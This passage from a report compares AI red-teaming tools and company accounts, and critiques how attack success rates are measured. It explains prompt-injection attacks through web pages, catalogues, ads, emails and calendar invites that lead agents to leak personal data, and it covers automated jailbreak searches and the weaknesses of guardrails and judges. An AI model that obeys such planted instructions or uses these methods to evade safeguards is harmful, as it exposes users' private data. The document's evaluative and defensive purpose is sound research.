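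The result may still rest on very few attempts. IBM's *ARES Usage* runs the personal-data example with an option that limits the test to the first five goals. If five independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. IBM intends this option for quick checks, but its project page opens with "Stop wondering if your AI is secure. Know for certain", and no test of this kind can provide that certainty.

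The same prompt may also get a different answer the next time. *AVISE* (2026), a paper on another testing framework, cites a finding that most such frameworks treat each run in isolation, although language models' randomness means that results from several runs should be combined. For the personal-data test, the company should send each prompt many times and report how often it worked.

A report also has to deal with attacks that never properly took place, for example because the target crashed or the attacking model refused to take part. *Reading the report*, from AWS's open-source Strands Agents kit for building agents, gives an example with six attacks, of which three succeeded, two failed and one was inconclusive. The example report gives a success rate of 60% and includes a note that one attack was left out. Counting the inconclusive attack as a successful defence would have lowered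 the rate to 50%.

### Stronger attacks and other targets

A model that refuses direct requests for personal data may still reveal it under stronger attacks, and ARES offers many of these. IBM's *ARES Strategies* lists known jailbreaks, 13 ways of encoding a request and several methods in which an algorithm searches for a prompt that works. In one of these methods, an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt while a filter discards weak versions before they reach the target. In another, one small model plans the attack, a second writes the messages and a third checks whether each step has worked. The example configuration lets them continue for up to 20 turns.

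IBM's ARES uses Microsoft's PyRIT for Crescendo, the multi-turn attack that Meta compared with GOAT, and NVIDIA's garak for the encoding attacks. Testers can run several attacks on the same goals and compare the results, according to IBM's *Strategy Configuration*.

Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* advises testers to use a mix of attacks, because the type of risk doesn't reliably predict which attack will work on a given target. That is a reason to be cautious about relying only on the tests that IBM's AI Atlas Nexus selects automatically.

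ARES can attack web services and agents built with IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, as well as models. One of IBM's examples measures how well Granite Guardian protects a model against known jailbreaks, encodings and Crescendo. Outsiders therefore have most of the software they would need to check the 0.03% claim, but they would also need to know which versions, attacks and judge IBM used.

The ready-made tests vary in how complete they are. IBM's *OWASP Mapping* links to worked examples for only two of the ten risks, prompt injection and misinformation. The example for sensitive information is private, and ARES doesn't support tests for supply-chain flaws, such as a tampered model file.

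The judge for prompt injection is also a poor fit for many products, because it uses HarmBench's criteria, which concern whether an answer is harmful. If an email assistant obeys a hidden instruction to forward invoices to a stranger, its answer might be "I've forwarded the invoices", which a judge looking for harmful content could easily mark as safe.

### Purple Llama and CyberSecEval

Meta's Purple Llama project, launched in December 2023, includes both tests and defences. In security, red teams attack and blue teams defend, and Meta chose purple because it thinks generative AI needs both.

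The tests belong to a series of cybersecurity benchmarks called CyberSecEval. Meta's description of the project, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, covers the first three versions:

| Version | What Meta added |
|---|---|
| 1 | How often a model suggests insecure code, and whether it helps with cyberattacks |
| 2 | Prompt injection, misuse of a code interpreter, and the model's hacking ability |
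| 3 | Prompt injection through images, targeted phishing, and hacking without human help |

Version 4 followed in 2025. The series began by checking whether a model writes bad code, and this version adds AutoPatchBench, a test of how well AI systems repair security flaws. Meta's *Llama Protections* lists AutoPatchBench among its resources for developers.

The first version omitted prompt injection. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, Willison complained that the whole release mentioned it only once, in a guide for developers, which incorrectly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. That description fits a jailbreak and leaves out indirect injections.

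Version 3 includes the study in which Meta's employees tried to hack a simulated network with and without Llama 3. It also includes a test of CodeShield, a scanner for insecure code. For each of several programming languages, people labelled 50 pieces of code written by language models, and Meta compared their labels with the scanner's. When CodeShield flagged code as insecure, it was right 96% of the time, and it found 79% of the insecure pieces. A developer can therefore take its warnings seriously, but code it doesn't flag may still be insecure.

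Meta licenses the benchmarks and CodeShield under the permissive MIT licence and the guardrail models under Llama licences. It is unclear whether Meta still maintains the project. A snapshot from March 2025 shows the last change to the code on 14 February, but Meta added LlamaFirewall to the same collection in April. Meta has since replaced Llama with the Muse models, and in its 2026 safety reports it gives much more attention to newer tests such as SIREN and StrongREJECT v2.

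### LlamaFirewall

LlamaFirewall is a defence for agents, not a testing tool, but its published evaluation is a good example of what a test can miss. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes three guardrails: PromptGuard 2, AlignmentCheck and CodeShield. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for typical jailbreak wording in the user's messages and in whatever the agent reads. AlignmentCheck uses a larger language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for.

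In their example, a travel agent reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to another server. PromptGuard 2 might flag the wording and remove the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck should detect that the agent is no longer planning a trip and stop it before it sends anything.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo:

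| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The two guardrails together stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also interrupted about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed, which may be too many for a product that people use all day. PromptGuard 2 alone stopped more than half of the attacks and interrupted very few of those tasks.

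Chennabasappa and colleagues got these results by running the guardrails over recorded sessions of ten models, so the attacker could not respond to the defences. The recordings also contained only one style of injection, and the researchers acknowledge that PromptGuard 2 might do worse against others. The adaptive attacker that Meta later used on Muse Spark would be a much harder test.

The scoring may have been generous too. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if a guardrail raised an alarm at any point in the recording. An alarm raised after the agent has transferred the user's money would be of little use, but the paper doesn't separate late alarms from earlier ones.

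PromptGuard's detection rate depends heavily on the test. The first version caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in Meta's earlier test, but only 21.2% of the English attacks in a new private benchmark, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The larger PromptGuard 2 model caught 97.5% of the same attacks. Meta had narrowed PromptGuard 2's scope to explicit jailbreak wording because the first version produced too many false alarms when used to detect other kinds of hijacking.

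AlignmentCheck, which Meta still called experimental, has to catch the subtler attacks. Meta tested it on 600 benchmark scenarios on a simulated phone, half of them harmless and half containing injections. With two different Llama models doing the checking, it caught over 80% of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the harmless scenarios, but it also slows the agent considerably. Meta released the scenarios, so other developers can test their own defences on them.

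### How DoomArena plants attacks

LlamaFirewall's recordings can't show how an agent would react to a different attack. DoomArena, from researchers at ServiceNow and several universities, inserts attacks while the agent is working. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) add it to existing simulations, such as an online shop where an agent serves customers, because it doesn't have its own tasks.

The tester makes three choices: which part of the simulation the attacker controls, which attack to use there, and what counts as success. To test a shopping agent, for example, a tester might assume that the attacker controls the product catalogue and wants the customer's name and postcode. The test would run as follows:

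1. A simulated customer asks the agent for help with an order.
2. The agent looks up a product in the catalogue.
3. A program called an attack gateway, which sits between the agent and the simulation, adds the attacker's text to the catalogue's answer.
4. The agent carries on with the task, and may or may not follow the planted instructions.
5. One check determines whether the attacker got the personal data, and another whether the customer got what they asked for.

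To test the agent against a dishonest customer instead, the tester changes the three choices and leaves the agent unchanged. Making these choices requires the tester to write down the threat model, which is vague in many of the companies' own reports. It also lets the tester use a more suitable measure of success than searching for refusals. If the attacker wants an unauthorised refund, DoomArena can check whether the agent issued one.

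Boisvert and colleagues first tried this on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In the airline tasks, a dishonest customer pressed the agent for compensation or upgrades it shouldn't give. In the shop tasks, the attack came through a hostile catalogue and aimed to extract personal data. A third test combined a dishonest customer with a hostile catalogue. The table gives the attack success rate without a defence, then with a second model (GPT-4o) monitoring the agent and stopping the task if it flagged a possible attack.

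| Attacker | GPT-4o agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (airline) | 29.3% / 22.7% | 2.7% / 0.7% |
| Catalogue (shop) | 34.8% / 8.7% | 39.1% / 11.3% |
| Both (shop) | 70.8% / 28.2% | 39.5% / 20.6% |

Claude was much better than GPT-4o at resisting attacks by the dishonest customer but no better at resisting attacks through the catalogue. A company that tested only the first kind could have chosen Claude for a shop without discovering its weakness to the second. The figures above come from the fuller table in the paper's appendix. The main table gives lower figures for the defended GPT-4o agent in the shop tasks, but these appear to be the results for GPT-4o mini.

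Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Boisvert and colleagues say that changing the attacker raised Claude's rate from 2.7% to 39.1% in the airline tasks, but their table shows that the 39.1% comes from the shop tasks. The tasks and the agent's design changed along with the attacker. For the combined attack, they left out trials in which the conditions for both attacks didn't occur, so 70.8% overstates how often an ordinary order would go wrong.

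DoomArena also records how often the attack and the customer's task both succeed. With the hostile catalogue, this happened in 18.0% of Claude's tasks. These are probably the most dangerous cases, because the customer gets the right order and has no reason to suspect that anyone has taken their data.

### Attacks on web agents

In a second experiment, agents used copies of a discussion site and an online shop while an attacker bought advertising space. On the discussion site, hidden text in banner ads succeeded in 80.7% of tasks against GPT-4o and 60.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pop-ups succeeded in 97.4% and 88.5%, respectively. Banners succeeded less often against both agents in the shop, so a rate measured on one website may not apply to another.

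The watching model reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero on the discussion site, but the agents then completed none of their tasks there. When the model detects an attack, it stops the agent. A competitor could therefore disable a shopping agent by buying an ad that contains hostile text. Removing the hostile text and letting the agent continue would be a better defence, if it can be done reliably.

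Boisvert and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, which caught none of the attacks on τ-bench. They had set it to flag only one of its 14 categories, misuse of a code interpreter, which has little to do with an improper refund. The paper's broader claim that guardrail models "seem to fail" therefore needs better evidence. Running DoomArena's attacks against LlamaFirewall, which Meta designed to guard against such attacks, would be a fairer test.

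The agents in these experiments used models from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The method should still work with newer models.

### Collections of tools

Installing several of these tools can take a team a lot of time, because they often need different versions of the same software. Databricks addresses this with BlackIce, a container image, which is a package that holds programs and everything they need to run. *BlackIce* (2025) is inspired by Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many tools for conventional security testing. BlackIce includes tools such as EleutherAI's Eval Harness and a collection of judges from Quotient AI.

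BlackIce makes it easier for a second team to repeat a test with the same software, but it doesn't make results from different tools comparable, since the tools may count successes differently.

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, or A.I.G., comes from Zhuque Lab, the team that attacks Tencent's own agents. The lab's audits found flaws in the software around AI models, similar to those in the supply-chain category that ARES leaves out.

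Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, has acquired testing software along with Chatterbox Labs, which used it on Amazon's Nova 2 during training.

### How the tools compare

| Tool | Target | Turns | Attacks | Judge | Licence | Version or publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Models, applications and agents | Single or multiple | Fixed or adaptive | Keywords, language models or custom checks | Apache 2.0 | 0.2.1 |
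| CyberSecEval | Mainly models | Depends on the test | Mostly fixed | Depends on the test | MIT | Version 4, 2025 |
| DoomArena | Agents in simulations | Multiple | Depends on the attack chosen | A check for each attacker's goal | Public code | April 2025 |
| BlackIce | Depends on the included tool | Depends on the tool | Fixed or adaptive | Depends on the tool | Open source | October 2025 |

ARES is probably the easiest tool to start with for a chatbot that only answers questions, provided the tester replaces the keyword judge. DoomArena suits an agent that reads text from strangers and can act on it better, but someone must first build a simulation of the product and a gateway for it.

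IBM and Meta say they use some of this software on their own systems. IBM's testers use ARES on Granite, and Meta used CyberSecEval 3 on Llama 3. Meta also says it uses LlamaFirewall in production, and reports that CodeShield completes about 90% of its checks there in under 70 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the scanner is fast enough for real products, but not that it stops attacks.

ServiceNow has attacked its Now Assist AI with an automated program, but the DoomArena experiments used an imaginary airline, two imaginary shops and a copy of a discussion site. DoomArena's web simulation also supports WorkArena, a set of office tasks on ServiceNow's platform. ServiceNow's customers would learn much more about the agents they are paying for if the same attacks were published for those tasks.

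## Can published attack success rates be compared?

Two published attack success rates rarely measure the same thing, even when both come from the same company. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing them to a flawed drug trial that sets the two-year survival of patients who took the drug against the three-year survival of patients who didn't. They argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and estimate them accurately (measurement validity).

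### The number of attempts

For Meta's July 2026 report on Muse Spark 1.1, Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions could get AI agents to carry out an attacker's goals. For each goal, it drew multiple attacks from a collection of strong ones and recorded a success if at least one worked.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
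| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 6.5% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 9.4% | 45.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 6.1% | 31.8% | 66.6% |

With one attempt, the attacks succeeded about 20 times as often against Muse Spark 1.0 as against Muse Spark 1.1, but with 100 attempts they succeeded less than three times as often. Meta could accurately publish either ratio, depending on how many attempts it chose to count.

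The formula applied to GOAT's repeated conversations, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for k attempts that each succeed with probability p, assumes that the attempts are independent and the goals equally difficult. For Muse Spark 1.1, it gives a success rate of about 3% for ten attempts and 26% for 100, close to what Gray Swan measured. For Muse Spark 1.0, it gives about 47% and 99.8%, far above the measured rates.

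The formula fails for the older model because some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Suppose a third of the goals are impossible and each attempt on the rest has a 9% chance of success. The success rate would be 6% for one attempt and 67% for 100, both close to Gray Swan's results, and by then the attacker would have achieved nearly every possible goal. For ten attempts, the same assumptions give 41%, well above the measured 31.8%, so the achievable goals probably differ in difficulty too. Against Muse Spark 1.1, most goals were still out of reach after 100 attempts, so uneven difficulty had less effect on the overall success rate.

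A reader therefore can't reliably convert a rate for one attempt into a rate for 100. The ranking of models can also change with the number of attempts. In the Gray Swan results that Meta published in April, attacks succeeded slightly more often against GPT-5.4 than against Gemini 3.1 Pro with one attempt (1.2% vs. 1.0%), equally often with ten (9.4% for both) and much less often with 100 (32.5% vs. 45.5%).

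Tests that report "pass@k" differ in what they count as an attempt. In Gray Swan's test, k is the number of different attacks. In the complex version of Search-PI, Meta repeated the same prewritten attack five times to calculate pass@5. In one of the July cybersecurity tests, Meta used pass@3 to mean the chance that at least one of the model's three answers broke the rules.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in an academic study of Llama 2. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. But the 89% came from choosing among 392 answers per request, while the 31% came from a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would work at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

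Simply repeating a request can produce a success rate that looks like the result of a sophisticated attack. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak but with a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. They recommend that anyone who reports the best of many attempts also report how well plain repetition works.

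### Counting requests or attempts

In its April test with 600 cyberattack requests, Meta sent each request once unchanged and once with each of 22 attack templates, which produced 13,800 answers per model. Meta counted a request as successful if any template worked, so the 9.0% attack success rate for Muse Spark means that 54 of the 600 requests succeeded.

If only one template had worked on each of those 54 requests, the successful attacks would make up 0.4% of the 13,800 answers. Meta doesn't report how many attacks succeeded in total, but it would be legitimate to count either by request or by answer. IBM's 0.03% jailbreak rate for Granite probably counts every attempt, so it isn't comparable with Meta's 9.0%.

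### The judge

Changing the judge nearly halved one of Meta's published attack success rates. In April, Meta reported that attacks on Muse Spark succeeded for 44.6% of the 202 behaviours in StrongREJECT v2. In July, it reported 25.2% for the same model and said it had improved the judge to reduce false positives. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 51.0% between the two reports.

Readers who combine the two reports could therefore overestimate other companies' progress as well as Meta's. Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 31.7% in April and Claude Opus 4.8 had 4.5% in July, but Meta gives no revised figure for the older model. If the new judge had lowered the April rate by about two-fifths, as it did for Muse Spark 1.0 and Gemini, that rate would be roughly 19%. Claude probably improved, but by less than the difference between the published figures.

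Small judging errors add up when the attacker has many attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers at random, the 70 single messages in Meta's StrongREJECT test would produce a false success for about half of the behaviours that the model had resisted every time. The real effect is probably smaller because plain refusals are easy to judge, but it helps explain why revising the judge made so much difference.

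*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful. The answers came from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other automated judges agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance.

The title makes judges sound worse than the experiment shows. The researchers left out every answer that the initial judge had marked safe, including most of the obvious refusals, so the other judges faced an unusually difficult set. The paper's figures for how often the initial judge was wrong are also inconsistent. It gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm.

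*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests Best-of-N, an attack that can try up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of recorded successes that people confirmed.

Judges can also miss successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A specialised classifier caught 97.4% of the answers people considered harmful (its recall), and people agreed with 83.5% of its harmful verdicts (its precision). Three general language models had similar or better precision, between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. Where people found 100 successful attacks, the classifier would report about 117, and the language models between about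 6 and 80.

Using the same judge for every model doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report:

measured rate = (share of successes caught × α) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different attack success rates when the true rates are the same. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each system and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This can happen if it correctly identifies 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, but correctly identifies 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the second. They also cite a real case in which judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1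 as harmful but rarely did so with other models.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depended heavily on both the model and its prompt template. Two companies that name the same judge model may therefore still be using quite different judges if their prompt templates differ.

Measured compliance rates can differ even when the models and requests are the same. Meta's April report gives two sets of results for 600 cyberattack requests sent with no attack technique applied, and Meta attributes most of the difference to the judge models. GPT-5.4 complied with 5.8% of the requests in one set and 0.8% in the other, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 18.2% to 21.0%. Meta says the ranking was largely consistent, but GPT-5.4 did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro in one set and slightly better in the other.

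### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A low attack success rate against fixed prompts is weak evidence of how a model will fare against an attacker who can respond to it. Meta's researchers had found this when a new Rainbow Teaming search raised the rate from 0.3% to 39%. The rate also depends on what an adaptive attacker can do. One of Meta's July tests used adaptive attacks on cybersecurity tasks from Poly-Guard, a public benchmark. The attack success rate for Muse Spark 1.1 was 2.8% with single messages and 11.2% with conversations of up to ten turns. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 12.1% and 28.1%.

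An adaptive attacker may also improve between tests. If Meta gives its StrongREJECT attacker a better model or new strategies, the success rate could rise even though the target hasn't changed.

Success rates also depend on which model the testers used to develop their attacks. In July, Meta tested 80 cyberattack requests with hostile developer instructions that it had optimised against early versions of Muse Spark 1.1. The attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time against the final version, 31.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 39.1% against GPT-5.5 and about 42% against Claude Opus 4.8.

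Attacks designed for Muse Spark should normally work best on Muse Spark. The opposite result suggests that Meta had made the final model resistant to this type of attack. Meta kept these particular instructions out of the training data, but its engineers knew the type of attack and could prepare for it, while the other companies could not. The gap might be much smaller with attacks developed against Claude or GPT-5.5.

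### The forbidden behaviours

The choice of behaviours can reverse the ranking of two models. In Meta's April report, the attack success rate on the 600 cyberattack requests was 9.0% for Muse Spark and 59.0% for GPT-5.4, but on StrongREJECT v2, which covers ten areas of harm, it was 44.6% for Muse Spark and 37.6% for GPT-5.4. The attacks and judges also differed, so the behaviours may not account for the whole reversal. A company could still give very different impressions of the same model depending on which of these tests it published.

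Some test prompts ask for nothing harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests used in their repetition experiment, all written by other researchers to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, and they considered seven others borderline and two acceptable. The test counts each answer to such requests as a successful attack, even though a model that answers them isn't necessarily unsafe.

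StrongREJECT v2 follows Meta's content policy, and the July report acknowledges that some of the content is harmful only in certain contexts and that other developers may handle it differently. Part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 51.0% could therefore reflect a more permissive policy rather than a failure to enforce a strict one.

### The model or the product

A product's guardrails can lower the attack success rate, although in the April jailbreak test Meta AI's system prompt raised it by more than the guardrails lowered it. In July, Meta's system-level defences reduced the rate for conversations on Poly-Guard from 11.2% to 6.9%. On RedCode, a test involving harmful code, the rate for conversations was 12.0% with or without them. Readers therefore can't calculate a product's rate by applying a standard reduction to the rate for the model alone.

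The summary table in Meta's July report mixes results for the model alone with results that include system-level defences. In the "Muse Spark 1.1" column, the 0.5% for StrongREJECT is for the model alone, but the 6.9% for Poly-Guard includes the defences. The report elsewhere defines "Muse Spark 1.1" as the model without them. Without the defences, its Poly-Guard result is 11.2%, which still beats the other models, but by less than the table suggests.

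### The settings of rival models

Meta switched off competitors' optional filters where the providers allowed it. The built-in checks that remained would tend to make the competitors' models look safer than they are on their own.

Meta used enterprise access to test other companies' models in April, and warns that such access may come with looser content rules than the companies' public products. It gives this as a likely reason for some of the high compliance rates without any attack, such as Claude Opus 4.6's 21.0%. That figure is relevant to a business with similar access, but it may not be the rate for the public Claude chatbot.

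The amount of reasoning can also affect results. In July, Gray Swan ran GPT-5.5 at a lower reasoning setting than Meta used in its own tests, and Claude Opus 4.8 at a different setting. Meta says both models might have resisted more attacks with more reasoning. In April, the summary table listed a FORTRESS score under GPT-5.4, but Meta's detailed results show that Scale AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro.

Written descriptions of results are sometimes unreliable. Meta wrote in July that Muse Spark 1.1 was more robust than GPT-5.5 on StrongREJECT v2 and matched Claude Opus 4.8. But its chart shows Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.5 tied at 0.5%, with Claude Opus 4.8 doing worse at 4.5%.

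### What a report needs to state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the threat model and the success rate before a test, checking that the prompts really ask for forbidden behaviour, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and type of attack. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* also recommends publishing precision and recall on a sample labelled by people, giving a corrected rate, and testing whether an attacker can fool the judge. For a company's published rate to be usable, the report should state at least:

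- the attacker's goals, the policy that forbids them, and how the testers chose the prompts
- the number of attempts per goal, and what counts as one attempt
- whether the rate is a share of attempts, requests or goals, with the number of successes and the total
- whether the attacker could adapt, how many turns it had, and which model the testers used to develop the attacks
- the judge, its instructions and threshold, and its measured errors on each model
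- the version, reasoning setting, system prompt, tools and guardrails of every system in the comparison
- the margin of error, and the false refusal rate for the same configuration

Companies should also keep a detailed record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs didn't contain enough information. With complete records, a company that changes its judge could rescore old answers and publish the success rates under both judges.

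## How do these accounts compare with those of Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA?

Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA only partly deserve their reputation for publishing more about red teaming than other large companies. Microsoft has published more practical lessons, describing what its testers learned from more than 100 products. Google has published detailed measured results on one type of attack, but Meta's 2026 reports on Muse Spark cover many more types. NVIDIA's description of its red teaming contains no results.

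The main accounts from Microsoft and Google date from 2025, and NVIDIA's is from about the same time. All three companies may have published more since, so this section compares particular documents rather than the companies' full practice.

### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The products included models and applications built on them, such as copilots and plugins. The red team only looks for problems, and the product teams fix them.

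The team breaks every attack down into the same five parts. In one of the paper's examples, a scammer attacks an assistant that summarises emails:

- **System:** the product under test, which is the email assistant.
- **Actor:** the person the testers imitate, in this case the scammer. It can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.
- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps. The scammer sends an email with hidden instructions that tell the assistant to show a malicious link.
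- **Weakness:** what makes the attack possible. Language models often can't tell instructions from data.
- **Impact:** the resulting harm. The user might click the link and install malware.

Where possible, the team matches the tactics and techniques to entries in MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods. This scheme suits agents better than IBM's Attack Atlas because it also records who planted an instruction and what data it could reach.

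Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the possible impact and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. They also say that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, particularly in combination. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in a less widely used language to find the names of a product's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to get the product to write a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private user data. Testing the model alone would have missed most of these steps.

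The paper also has five case studies:

- An image-reading model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the testers put the instructions on a picture.
- Testers connected a jailbroken language model to speech software to make an automated phone scammer.
- Testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.
- An image generator had to decide the gender of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss".
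- An application that processed videos relied on an outdated component, which could have let an attacker reach internal systems.

Only the last one describes a fix. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network, but the paper doesn't mention a retest.

The case studies would help someone plan a test, but they contain very few numbers. "Often complied" could mean 40% of the time or 90%. In the gender test, the team sent each prompt to the generator 50 times and labelled the images by hand, so it must have had the counts, but the paper shows only four sample images. The paper also doesn't name the products in the case studies, so customers can't tell whether they use one of them.

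Microsoft did name its small Phi-3 models, which it put through several rounds of attacks and fixes. It also tested the later Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Their resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in their safety training, but again the paper gives no rates.

Microsoft has released a toolkit, PyRIT, that includes sets of prompts, converters that disguise them, automated attack strategies and scorers that judge the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it moved their work from fully manual testing to manual testing with automated support. They still rely on specialists to judge answers about subjects such as medicine and weapons, because language models judge those less reliably.

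### Google's attacks on Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, ask a much narrower question. They wanted to know whether text hidden in an email or calendar event could get Gemini to send a user's private information to an attacker. A test works like this:

1. The researchers generate a conversation that contains a fictitious passport number, social security number or password reset token.
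2. The simulated user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a meeting invitation.
3. Gemini retrieves the text, which includes the attacker's instruction.
4. A program checks whether Gemini then calls the function that would send the private information to the attacker.

The check is hard to dispute, unlike a judgement about whether an answer is harmful. The attacker doesn't know what is in the conversation, so a good instruction has to work in many conversations. For each attack method, Google reports the share of conversations in which the best instruction stole the information. At a rate of 70%, an attacker could send one email to many people and succeed with about 70% of those whose assistant reads it.

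Google used three automated methods to find these instructions. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a language model writes many versions and keeps the most promising. In Actor-Critic, one model writes the instruction and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random pieces of text and keeps those that make success more likely. Actor-Critic and Beam Search also require the probability of the target model giving a particular response, which outsiders may only be able to estimate.

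At least one attack method succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0. Finding a highly successful instruction cost less than $10.

The researchers then tested eight defences, such as paraphrasing the retrieved text or having a second model look for signs of an attack. They tried each defence with instructions developed against the undefended model and with adaptive instructions, which were developed against the defence itself. The adaptive instructions did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons. They did worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defence hindered the program's search for a good attack but did not make the model much safer. Testing with both kinds of instruction guards against overrating such a defence.

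Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with the responses it should have given, then ran the three methods again. The table shows the success rates for stealing a passport number, first against Gemini 2.0 and then against Gemini 2.5.

| Attack method | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% / 53.6% | 100% / 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% / 40.8% | 96.8% / 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% / 4.2% | 98.6% / 0% |

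Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47%, but it is an average fall of about 47 percentage points. The average also obscures the most worrying result, that TAP still worked almost every time through the calendar. Google had left the calendar out of the training data to test whether the model's resistance would carry over to a new tool.

Google had also tried 1,799 prompts containing instructions developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's security if they had run only this test. Meta's Rainbow Teaming experiment had shown the same problem, but only on a small Llama model.

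Adding a simple warning not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success rate through the calendar to 6.2%. Such a warning could also interfere with requests that require sharing private information, such as sending a user's passport number to a travel agent.

These results are for the model alone. Google says its products have additional guardrails, but doesn't report how often the attacks get past them. The tests also assume that Gemini always retrieves the hostile text, whereas goose often failed to retrieve it at Block.

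### NVIDIA's red teamers and garak

NVIDIA has one team that attacks language models and another that attacks AI systems more generally. Their findings influence whether NVIDIA releases a model, and the company says it postpones a release if the model doesn't meet expectations. It doesn't say how often this has happened or give an example. The findings also go into Model Card++, NVIDIA's documentation for each model.

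NVIDIA's account is more informative about how testers think. Researchers from NVIDIA and several outside institutions interviewed dozens of people who attack language models, including security professionals, hobbyists and artists. The researchers identified 35 techniques and grouped them into 12 strategies. Some change the form of the words, for instance by encoding them, while others use persuasion or move the conversation into a fictional world.

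Much of the work depends on intuition. A tester who senses that the model is about to refuse may back off or start a new chat. If the model seems close to complying, the tester may keep trying small variations. Another person would find it hard to repeat such a test exactly, but NVIDIA doesn't consider this a problem because it sees the purpose of red teaming as finding new failures, not measuring how often known ones occur.

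Once someone has found an attack, NVIDIA can store it in garak, its open-source testing tool, and try it on other models. It checks for more than 120 categories of vulnerability and works with almost any model, but the number of categories doesn't measure how NVIDIA's own models perform.

### Comparing the companies

The first table shows what each company attacked, who carried out the tests, and whether outsiders could repeat them.

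| Company | What it attacked | Attackers and time | Could outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Models, copilots and other applications | Internal team; time not given | No, although they can use PyRIT |
| Google | Gemini with simulated email and calendar tools | Automated attackers; number of queries given | Partly; the method is clear, but the public model has extra guardrails |
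| NVIDIA | Models and infrastructure | Two internal teams; time not given | No, although they can use garak |
| Meta | Models, a chatbot and simulated agents | Programs and outside firms; about 149 hours of manual work by one firm | Partly; several main tests are private |
| Amazon | Mainly Nova models | Staff, programs and outside firms; time rarely given | No |
| Salesforce | Models and assistants | Employees and a vendor; several weeks for one exercise | No; its main tool is internal |
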